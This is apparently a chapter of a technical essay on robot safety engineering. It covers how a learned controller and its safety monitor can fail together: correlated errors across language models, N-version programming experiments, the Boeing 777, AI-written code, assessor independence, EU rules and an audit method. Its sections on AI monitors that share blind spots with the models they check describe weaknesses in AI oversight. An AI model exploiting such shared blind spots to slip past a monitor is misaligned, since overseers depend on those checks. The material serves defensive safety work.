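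Most evidence on shared errors comes from language models, because their answers to thousands of test questions are public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

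Sharing a provider raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the first set and 2.2 on the second. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on the first set, the only one with enough information to test this. Accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their providers and architectures differed. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

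Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of accuracy in more detail in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes on the multiple-choice tests used. A preliminary search for the cause suggested that harder questions explained little of this trend.

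These results do not show how often a monitor fails at the same moment as the controller. Two models can prefer the same wrong answers but rarely be wrong on the same question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured joint failures directly, by having 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a share

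p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With one method of reading the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit was so small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces them to 6.3%. An accurate monitor from the controller's own family can therefore be safer than a less accurate one from a different family.

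When errors are rare, though, correlation matters much more. Suppose a controller and a monitor each miss one person in 1,000, with a ρ of 0.26. If their errors were independent, the monitor would miss one in 1,000 of the people the controller misses. By the formula, it misses 0.001 + 0.26 × 0.999, or about 26% of them. With a ρ of 0.36 it would miss 36%, so using a different family would help noticeably, but the monitor would still be far from independent. These figures assume that the correlation stays the same at such low error rates, which may not be true.

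Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k models with an average error correlation φ, the panel is worth about

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

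Any one of a robot's monitors can stop it, so they do not have to vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A robot that stops whenever any monitor objects likewise benefits when only one monitor is right, but it also stops for every monitor's false alarms.

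The amount of shared error varies with the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 17 models tested on a set of mathematics problems failed on the same 5.2% of them, while each of 130 difficult science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

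Mistakes in an answer key can also make models appear to share mistakes. For models from six companies, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 under the original scoring and 0.21 after a provisional review of the answers. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 41 questions.

None of these studies tested a robot's person detector. The closest is *Verification Mirage* (2026), in which six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had produced them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. This is a good reason not to use a copy of the controller's model as the monitor. A robot maker still has to measure how often the controller and monitor both miss the same hazard, using the hazards its robot faces, and repeat the measurement after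 every update from either supplier.

### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which combines a robot computer, safety software, example applications and an inspection service. Other companies supply some of the parts:

| Part | NVIDIA supplies | Other companies supply |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer | The IGX Thor module, with its safety island | Arm's CPU core design, and complete systems built around the module |
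| Safety microcontroller | Reference firmware | Chips, from partners such as Infineon |
| Operating software | Halos Core, including a hypervisor | The QNX operating system, from BlackBerry |
| Safety applications | The Outside-In Safety Blueprint | Applications based on it, from companies such as KION |
| Assessment | An inspection lab | The final certificate |

The inspection lab has accreditation from ANAB, a US accreditation board. NVIDIA describes the route to a certificate as follows:

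1. A robot or computer maker asks the lab to check whether its product integrates Halos correctly.
2. NVIDIA's experts compare the product with Halos parts that have already passed an assessment. They then issue an inspection certificate and a report.
3. The maker takes these to an outside certification company, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides on the final certificate for the whole system.

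Agility is the first company to adopt Halos for Robotics. It is building IGX Thor and Halos Core into the system that detects people around its Digit humanoid, and will use the lab before seeking outside certification.

The main argument for this arrangement is that robot makers don't have to assess the whole platform again. They can concentrate on their own application, and when one customer finds a fault, NVIDIA can correct it for all its customers.

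A single supplier can also prevent integration errors. Halos Core collects hardware errors from across the Thor chip and sends them to the safety island and the safety microcontroller. A robot maker who built this reporting from several companies' manuals could easily leave an error signal unconnected, as with the stopped oscillator on the AM69.

It is unclear how much of the assessment was complete at launch. NVIDIA's technical description says that outside assessments confirm compliance for both cars and robots. But NVIDIA's press release from the same day says that TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor and the Halos software for robotics, building on TÜV SÜD's inspection for cars.

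The argument against this arrangement is that one mistake can reach every layer. Suppose an NVIDIA engineer leaves a certain overheating error off the list that Halos Core forwards. Neither the safety island nor the safety microcontroller receives the error, even though another company made the microcontroller. NVIDIA's reference firmware also contains no response to the error. The lab checks the robot against the same incomplete list and finds nothing wrong. The outside certifier could still discover the omission, but much of the time that pre-assessed parts save comes from not examining them again.

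The NRC similarly warns that combining functions on one digital platform, or having them share networks, controllers or power supplies, can reduce the diversity and independence of a nuclear plant's systems.

A robot maker can keep many of the benefits of Halos and remove part of this coupling by writing its own firmware for the safety microcontroller. The firmware could read a separate temperature sensor and cut motor power without needing an error message from Thor. This would protect against the missing overheating error, but not against a mistake in how the robot maker specified the stop.

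### What a second supplier costs

Suppliers can misunderstand each other wherever their products connect. For example, a controller might report a speed of zero when its speed sensor has no data, while the monitor's supplier takes zero to mean that the robot is standing still. Both products match their manuals, but if the sensor cable breaks, the monitor may let someone approach a moving robot.

Two suppliers also have two update schedules. If one company releases the controller's and monitor's software together four times a year, the robot maker has four new combinations to test. If separate companies release four controller updates and three monitor updates on different dates, there are seven. Skipping some updates reduces testing but may leave a known fault in the robot for longer.

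The robot maker may also learn less about each part. A second supplier may share its safety documents only under a nondisclosure agreement, as NVIDIA does with its application note. If the robot maker can't show one supplier's documents to the other, neither supplier can check the combination. This restriction also makes it harder to find out whether both products use the same core, compiler or training images.

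The second supplier may be worse than the first. Preckshot warns that choosing an organization with little experience of reactor protection may guarantee diversity, but also many basic errors that a more experienced one would avoid.

These costs are lowest for a monitor with a narrow task. A device that cuts motor power when a joint exceeds a fixed speed needs only a few wires and a short program that rarely changes, and the robot maker can check all of it. Buying a complete person-detection system from a second supplier costs much more, and its neural network may still miss many of the same people the first system misses.

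## Separate design teams and assessors

A robot maker can buy its learned controller and its safety monitor from different companies and still have one group of engineers write the requirements for both. Suppose these engineers write that the robot must stop when a person comes within 1 meter, and both development teams measure that distance from the robot's body. If the arm reaches 80 cm beyond the body, a person 1.1 meters from the body may be only 30 cm from the robot's hand, and neither system will react.

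It can help to have one team build the AI and another build the monitor, and to have people who built neither judge whether the monitor is good enough.

| Mistake | Do separate builders help? | Does a separate assessor help? |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in one system's code | Yes, the other system still works | Only if the assessor's tests or reading reach it |
| An ambiguous requirement | Only if the teams read it differently | Yes, if the assessor asks what it means |
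| A missing requirement | No, both teams leave it out | Yes, if the assessor looks for hazards beyond the list |
| A habitual mistake of an AI coding tool | Only if the teams use different tools | Less, if the assessor relies on the same tool |
| A test skipped to meet a deadline | No | Yes, if the assessor can block the release |

A separately built monitor can stop the robot even when nobody has noticed the controller's mistake. An assessor has to find the mistake before the robot goes into use, but can question requirements that builders usually have to accept.

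### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority result. Its supporters expected the teams to make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same short specification, which stated what to calculate but not how. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests, so that the screening would not remove mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs.

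Most of the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many.

Programmers working far apart still wrote programs that failed together. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures were correlated with those of a program by a student who had none. Programs could fail together because of different faults, some of them in unrelated parts of the code, so comparing two systems' code for identical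 mistakes would not reveal how often they fail together.

Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, roughly an eighteenth of the average for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been below 2 per million.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a method that requires separate teams and other measures, such as rules for isolating the teams and handling their questions. The critics argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom process, with a small program and too little testing. In a UCLA study of six versions of a flight-control program, the critics had found only one identical pair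 of faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. The flight-control study counted faults rather than joint failures, so it did not test whether the programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics used a development method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures.

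The reply is convincing on independence. The critics had a stronger case about quality, because later experiments with stricter procedures produced fewer shared faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes one in which 11 of 12 versions had no known faults after two rounds of acceptance tests. In that experiment, a coordinator sent all the teams every correction to the specification and checked that they acted on it.

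Bishop also argues that the missile program may be close to a worst case, because it combines many conditions with a logical OR. The result is true if any condition is true, so an error in one condition can change the result only on inputs where all the others are false. These inputs are the same for every version, so if they make up 1% of all inputs, two unrelated errors can cause joint failures about 100 times as often as independence predicts.

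A robot's monitor often has this structure too. For example, it may stop the robot if a joint moves too fast, a person is too close or a signal arrives late. An error in the distance check matters only when nothing else stops the robot.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they studied. Their result still shows that a robot maker cannot assume independence just because two teams worked separately.

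### Mistakes in the specification

Knight and Leveson attributed the joint failures in their experiment to the programmers, not the specification. In other experiments that Bishop reviews, the specification was the main source of shared faults.

At KfK, a nuclear research center in Karlsruhe, Germany, three teams each wrote a version of a program for shutting down a reactor. Of the 104 faults found, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of the 12 from the specification. Ten faults were common to two of the three versions.

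Testers often work out the correct answers from the same document the programmers used. In the robot example, a tester who also measures distance from the robot's body will record a pass when the robot ignores someone 30 cm from its hand.

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) had teams of experienced programmers in England, Norway and Finland write a simple reactor protection program. Comparing the versions revealed no mistakes in design or coding. Every fault came from something missing or ambiguous in the requirements. Five faults were each in only one version, because the teams had understood the requirements differently, and two were in two versions.

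Disagreement between teams can therefore reveal a bad requirement before release. If one team measures the distance to a person from the robot's body and the other measures it from the nearest moving part, their systems will calculate different distances when the person is near the robot's hand. Engineers can run both systems on the same recorded scenes and investigate every difference. In a repeat of PODS, comparisons like this found 31 of 33 faults. The method works only for quantities that both the controller and the monitor calculate, and it can't detect a requirement that both teams misread in the same way.

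Bishop warns that if each team works from its own specification to avoid this problem, the two documents may not mean the same thing. He suggests considering protection that works differently. A robot could have one monitor that keeps it away from people and another that limits how hard it can push. If the distance requirement is wrong, the force limit still reduces the injury.

### Eckhardt and Lee's model

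Two teams can fail on the same inputs even if they share no information and their specification is correct, because different teams tend to find the same cases difficult. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of this in 1985, and Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) explain its central idea in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Averaging over all inputs, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two separately written versions fail together with probability

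E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the prediction from independence. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so in this model two versions can do no better than independence predicts, and they match that prediction only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of inputs never cause a failure and that each version fails on the other 10% with probability 0.01.

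1. One version fails with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³.
2. Independence would give two versions a joint failure probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.
3. In fact, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, ten times as often.

In this example, the two versions fail independently on any particular input. But if one has failed, the input must be hard, so the probability that the other fails rises from 0.1% to 1%. In the earlier notation, P(M | C) is ten times P(M).

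In the extreme case, a mistaken requirement makes every version fail on the same inputs. If those are 0.1% of all inputs, two versions fail together with probability 10⁻³, the same as one version alone, so the second adds no protection.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work in different ways and so find different inputs hard. Their version replaces the variance with a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the controller and the monitor each find 10% of inputs hard, fail on a hard input with probability 0.01, and never fail on the rest. If 1% of all inputs are hard for both, they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, the same as if their failures were independent. If no input is hard for both, they never fail together.

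The monitor's team has reason to use a different method from the controller's team, as well as a different office. For example, a camera-based neural network may struggle with glare and a laser scanner with glass, so they would fail together mainly in scenes with both glare and glass.

The model averages over all the versions teams might write, so a particular pair can do much better or worse. Bishop describes pairs of PODS faults that never caused a joint failure, because one program could err only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0. Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids the question of difficulty because it depends on whether the monitor has any faults at all.

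### The Boeing 777

Boeing had to decide whether separate programming teams were worthwhile for the 777, which entered service in 1995. It was Boeing's first airliner with full *fly-by-wire* controls, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the wings and tail. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in computing, electrical and hydraulic power, and communication. According to FlightGlobal, two dedicated generators on each engine power the flight controls, which can also draw on the aircraft's main supply.

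Three digital flight computers calculate the commands. Each contains three different processors, made by AMD, Intel and Motorola. Garlington (1996), an engineer at Lockheed, recalled in a newsgroup reply that the processors all ran the same source code, built with three different compilers.

An error in one chip design or compiler would therefore normally affect only one processor in each computer, and comparison with the other two could reveal it. A mistake in the source code would affect all nine processors.

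Boeing had first tried three isolated coding teams, according to Bernd, a user of a pilots' forum who quotes Yeh's explanation for the change. Yeh gave these reasons:

- University research, including the work at UCLA, had shown that separately developed programs can contain similar errors.
- In Boeing's experience, the most common source of errors was basic requirements that were wrong or misunderstood.
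- Programmers who talk closely with the engineers who write the requirements misunderstand them less often. They can also point out the software's limits while the requirements are still being written. Keeping the teams apart prevented this.

The KfK and PODS results support Yeh's view of requirements, but they do not show that Boeing had to choose between isolation and close contact. In the stricter experiments Bishop describes, a coordinator answered the teams' questions and sent every correction to all of them. This arrangement keeps programmers from copying each other's solutions but still lets them ask what a requirement means. It is slower than direct conversation, and the coordinator can pass one misunderstanding to every team.

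Airbus instead used flight computers that work in pairs, according to Bishop. One computer in each pair checks the other, which runs different software. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over.

Boeing kept some diversity in the 777. The four units that drive its control surfaces are mainly analog, and they can follow the pilot's commands directly if the flight computers fail. This backup does less than the computers but does not run their code. A simple joint-speed cutoff can play the same role in a robot, even if the same engineers specify everything else.

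### Programs written by AI coding tools

Two teams that never meet may now use the same AI model to write their code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, AI tools that write and test programs largely on their own. The study gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests.

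On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of those expected joint failures involve one poor program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with an expected total of fewer than three.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle can be very large even when they are close together. The mistake appeared in programs from several companies' tools. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs failed on some inputs.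 In 81 of those pairs, they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for N-version programming with agents. But leaving out the worst program would have lowered the average to about 173 without any voting. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing the best tool would have worked better than the average majority vote.

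Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 models, five programming languages and 224 contest problems chosen to be neither trivial nor too hard. Voting among three programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, which is 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was only 27%.

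Changing the model reduced joint failures more than changing the language, and rewording the request made almost no difference. A team that asks the same model for a "creative" second version will therefore probably get little protection. Joint failures were also more pronounced on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Safety monitors often have to handle such values, for instance when a robot joint is at the end of its range.

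A controller with a monitor is most like a pair of programs that fails only if both fail. Almeida and colleagues tested such pairs on three small problems, using programs from 14 models and programs that people had written before AI coding tools were common. The table shows how many times more often a single program failed than a pair on the Factovisors problem, for programs that failed once in 100,000 tests on average.

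| Pair | Improvement over one program |
|---|---|
| Two AI-written programs | 119 times |
| Two human-written programs | 212 times |
| One of each | 407 times |
| Prediction from independence | 100,000 times |

The mixed pair did best, but it still failed about 250 times as often as it would have if its two programs failed independently. Almeida and colleagues advise caution about results for such reliable programs, because one remaining type of fault can dominate the results. The ranking also changed between problems, and on one of the others, pairs of AI-written programs did much better than pairs of human-written ones.

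That problem shows how a shared misunderstanding arises. A program receives two numbers and has to examine every number between them. About 43% of the human-written programs failed 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, compared with about 2.5% of those from commercial AI models. The first number was larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so many programmers had evidently assumed that the smaller number would come first.

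On the third problem, the results were reversed. Many AI-written programs failed tests that most human-written programs passed, possibly because the AI-written programs did not produce the exact output format required.

These results favor having people write a robot's short monitor by hand when an AI tool has written the controller's software. This need not take much work, since the MIT project's monitor had only 82 lines. A programmer who asks an AI assistant for help with those lines loses part of the benefit, and Almeida and colleagues note that their old human-written programs do not represent today's mix of human and AI programming. Newer models will make fewer mistakes than those tested, but the remaining mistakes may not be independent.

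### Who judges whether the monitor is good enough

Because Boeing relied on one source program, testers and assessors had more errors to find, and they had little time. The Seattle Times reported in *Computer With Wings* (1995) that the final version of the 777's key flight-control software arrived 11 months late, four weeks before the first delivery to an airline. Boeing had planned to use finished software for its test flights, but the FAA let it start them with versions still in development.

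FAA officials considered the changes reasonable and said testing had caught any significant problems. But Jim Treacy, an FAA expert on aircraft computers, told the newspaper that everything could move except the certification date.

To protect assessors from such pressure, safety standards require them to have some independence from the developers. In IEC 61508-1, which covers management and assessment, the degree of independence required depends on the safety integrity level. Koopman's *Independence and Safety* describes the four degrees of independence in the car standard ISO 26262, I0 to I3.

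| The assessor is | IEC 61508-1 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| A different person | Enough for SIL 1 and sometimes SIL 2 | I0 and I1 |
| From a different team | No separate degree | I2 |
| From a different department | Enough for SIL 2 and sometimes SIL 3 | I3 |
| From a different organization | Enough for every level and required for SIL 4 | Not required |

For SIL 2 and SIL 3, IEC 61508-1 calls for the more independent assessor when the developers lack experience with similar designs, or when the design is unusually complex or new. A monitor with a learned person detector will often meet at least one of these conditions. The "different organization" can be part of the same company if it has separate management and resources.

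Koopman objects that the car standard's degrees of independence assume a well-run company. An assessor from another department may own stock options that lose their value if the product is late, or may fear being fired by an executive whose bonus depends on the release. The chief executive can face similar pressure. Koopman instead calls a review independent if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular result.

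Competence matters because developers can easily persuade a reviewer who doesn't understand their technology. A reviewer who knows relays and light curtains may not think to ask whether the training images included people kneeling.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, comes closer to Koopman's definition. It requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence, and it bars people who took part in the development from acting as assessors. A consultant who helps a robot maker prepare for an assessment therefore cannot also carry it out independently. The question of independence also applies to NVIDIA's inspection lab, which checks robots built with NVIDIA's own parts, although an outside company issues the final certificate.

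Koopman also points out that even a fully independent assessor does not keep an unsafe robot off the market if managers can ignore a negative report. Requiring the assessor's approval before release gives managers who want to meet a deadline a reason to fix problems early.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure, which makes the Helix 02 control system, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleged that Figure had fired him that September, days after he made detailed safety complaints. He said he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company had weakened a safety plan after presenting it to investors.

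Figure responded that it had dismissed him for poor performance. It called the allegations false and said that it would discredit them in court.

These are the two sides' claims, not findings. Whichever side is right, a separate safety department offers limited protection if the executives who want the release can fire its head. An outside assessor is at less risk of being fired, but still depends on the robot maker for fees and perhaps future work.

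### The EU Machinery Regulation

From January 20, 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessor for some learned safety systems. The regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces an older directive under which manufacturers can assess most machines themselves.

The regulation lists a few kinds of products that a *notified body* must assess. A notified body is an organization that a national government has designated and that must be independent of the manufacturer. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body has to assess only those systems, not the whole machine.

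The notified body can examine a sample product, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each unit. If the body has approved a sample, the manufacturer must tell it about changes that could affect safety. These would normally include retraining a person detector that the monitor relies on. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Investigators could use these records to see whether the controller and the monitor missed the same person.

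These rules give robot makers a reason to keep machine learning out of the monitor. A learned controller that performs no safety function does not put a robot on the list, so a maker that uses a conventional monitor with its own sensors and stop path may avoid the compulsory outside assessment. A perception system that can switch off a forklift's protection is harder to keep off the list, because people's safety depends on its results.

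The list is less clear about a neural network that stops learning before the robot is sold. "Self-evolving" could describe any behavior the network acquired by learning, or only behavior that changes during use. On the narrower reading, a monitor with a fixed person detector might not need the compulsory assessment, even though the detector might miss kneeling people as often as one that keeps learning.

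## How to audit the shared parts of a deployed robot

An outside auditor, such as a notified body, an insurer or a large customer, sees a finished robot and whatever documents its maker provides. The main question is whether one fault can make the learned controller dangerous and also prevent the safety monitor from stopping the robot. An auditor can look for such faults in seven steps:

1. Name the hazard and the safe state.
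2. Draw the monitor's whole chain, from the sensor that detects the hazard to the motor that has to stop.
3. List everything in that chain that the controller also uses or can affect. Go through power, clocks, silicon, sensors and data, the stop path, suppliers and design teams.
4. For each shared element, ask which single fault there would defeat both systems.
5. Rate the protection. The fault is *contained* if the robot still reaches its safe state, *exposed* if it does not, and *unknown* if the evidence does not settle the question.
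6. Test the ratings on a restrained robot.
7. Record what nobody could check.

The auditor needs a rule for couplings whose status is unknown. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's guidance on system safety in large aircraft, treats any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure. An auditor who adopts this rule classifies an unknown coupling as exposed until someone produces evidence that it is not. This rule is strict, but a more lenient one would reward makers for withholding documents.

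### Dependent failure analysis

Steps 3 to 5 resemble the *dependent failure analysis* in Part 9 of the car standard ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018). Engineers look for *initiators*, which are root causes that can make several elements fail, and for the *coupling factors* through which the effects spread. For example, a worn voltage regulator is an initiator, and the power rail it feeds is a coupling factor.

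Young and Walker (2018) count seven groups of initiators in Part 9. On a robot, they could look like this:

- *Shared resources*: one battery or operating system serves both systems.
- *Shared information*: both use the same camera image.
- *Communication*: the monitor receives a late or corrupted message.
- *Unintended interfaces*: the controller overwrites the monitor's memory.
- *Identical components*: both contain the same faulty chip.
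- *Systematic coupling*: one compiler or one engineer introduces the same mistake into both.
- *Insufficient protection from the environment*: heat or water reaches both.

Chonnad, Iacob and Litovtchenko, in *Dependent Failure Analysis For Safety-Critical IP And SoCs*, recommend searching both top-down and bottom-up. A top-down search starts with the accident and works back to what could lead to it, which keeps the work focused on dangerous events. A bottom-up search starts with a possible cause, such as a failed clock, and follows its effects, so it can find causes that nobody thought of when imagining the accident.

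For software, an auditor can use the more detailed list in *DFA failure initiators*, from Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software. Its 35 entries include the scheduler, exhausted memory, a message that reaches only some of its receivers, and developers with the same social and cultural background. The project's template, *DFA (Dependent Failure Analysis)*, requires a "yes" or "no" for every entry and a reason for each "no", so a reader can't mistake an entry left blank for a harmless one. The list has no entry for training images, so an auditor of a robot has to add one.

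### Three analyses from aviation

Aircraft engineers divide the search into three analyses, which the FAA describes as follows:

- *Zonal safety analysis* takes one area of the aircraft at a time and examines everything installed there, including the routes of cables and the damage that maintenance errors could do.
- *Particular risk analysis* takes one outside event, such as a fire, a fluid leak, a burst tire or lightning, and follows all its effects.
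- *Common mode analysis* takes failures that the safety argument treats as independent and looks for a mistake or component failure that could cause them together.

An auditor might open the robot's battery compartment to see what a technician could crush, trace where water from a ceiling sprinkler would go, and check whether the controller and the monitor use the same software library.

A zonal analysis requires access to the robot itself. Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014) point out in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* that engineers mostly base safety analyses on schematics, which do not sufficiently cover the physical installation. For example, two wires on opposite sides of a drawing may run through the same hole in the frame.

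SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) describes the detailed methods. For common mode analysis, it provides a questionnaire of typical causes, which engineers adapt to their project and apply to each assumption of independence.

Aviation authorities from Brazil, the European Union, the United States and Canada found that this leaves too much open for mistakes in requirements, design and code. They explain why in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*, the result of talks between 2022 and 2025. They recommend a separate assessment in which engineers first list every place where one mistake could defeat an assumption of independence, even if the designers believe they have already dealt with it, and only then judge the protection.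 An auditor can follow the same order, so that no coupling is left off the list just because a designer is confident it has been handled.

The authorities also warn against choosing the wrong level of detail. If engineers treat a flight-control computer as one block, they may overlook a mistake that affects both a function and its monitor. If they examine every filter separately, each one looks simple, and they may miss errors in how the parts interact. For a robot, "AI module" is too broad an entry in the audit, but "person detector" is about right.

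ARP4761A applies to new designs and design changes, not to products in service, so the auditor of a deployed robot also needs repair records, incident reports and the update history. The standard leaves out security threats, so the list of couplings should also include any password that gives access to both the controller and the monitor.

### An invented robot: hazard, safe state and chain

Suppose an auditor examines a wheeled robot that carries boxes through a warehouse at up to 1.5 meters per second. One 48-volt battery powers everything. The robot's AI module contains a safety island and a GPU that runs the learned controller. The robot also has a separate safety microcontroller. The hazard is that the robot drives into a person standing or kneeling in its path. In its safe state, the robot stands still with its brakes on and no motor torque.

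The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 requires a written specification for each safety function, so if the maker cannot produce one, that is the auditor's first finding. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what the specification must contain, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the behavior when power fails, the conditions for restarting, and which function takes priority if two conflict.

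A robot that stops completely can cause other problems, such as blocking a fire door. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorization triggers the correct response. The auditor should ask the operator as well as the maker whether the safe state is acceptable everywhere the robot goes.

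The monitor's chain runs as follows:

1. A camera takes an image.
2. A neural network on the GPU processes the image. A person detector looks for people in the result, and the learned controller uses the same result to steer.
3. The safety island checks the detector's output. While nobody is within 1 meter of the robot in its path, the island sends a permission message every 10 milliseconds. The messages travel over the network that also carries the controller's speed commands.
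4. The safety microcontroller, which has its own oscillator, keeps two stop wires at 24 volts while the messages arrive. It switches both off after 30 milliseconds without a message.
5. If either wire goes dead, safe torque off blocks the motors and springs apply the brakes.

The 1-meter limit determines how quickly this chain must react. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.5²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.45 meters to stop. It covers the other 0.55 meters in about 0.37 seconds, so the chain must detect the person and engage the brakes within that time.

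The chain has to extend to the motors. The Certification Management Team stresses that a mistake must not affect both a function and the monitor's response to it. A drawing that ended at the safety island would leave out the network, the stop wires and the drives.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Schematics | Which regulator, oscillator and wires each part uses in the design | Where the cables run, what is inside the chips, or whether the factory followed the drawing |
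| Safety manuals | Which faults a part detects, and under what conditions | Whether the robot maker met those conditions |
| Software inventories | Which libraries, operating systems and model files each system contains | Whether two different models learned from the same images |
| Contracts | Who supplies each part, who may change it and who must announce changes | What the supplier actually delivered |
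| Interviews | How people understood the requirements, and which shortcuts they took | Anything the speakers do not know or will not say |

The auditor should read the chips' safety manuals especially closely. A chip designer cannot foresee every product that will use the chip, so the manual lists *assumptions of use*, which are measures the buyer has to add. According to Chonnad and colleagues, these include protection outside the chip against dependent failures. For example, a manual might require a separate circuit to monitor the supply voltage. The auditor should check that the robot's board has each required circuit, because the chip's safety rating doesn't apply without it.

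Assumptions made for cars may not hold for robots. *Automotive and Industrial Functional Safety E/E System Design* (Staebler, Yamanaka and Vemuri, 2022) explains that the car standard accounts for a driver's ability to notice faults and respond. The standard therefore allows a car's safety mechanism to be unavailable after a single fault, as long as self-tests or the driver can discover the problem. A warehouse robot has no driver, and in most industrial systems the safety function must still work after a single fault.

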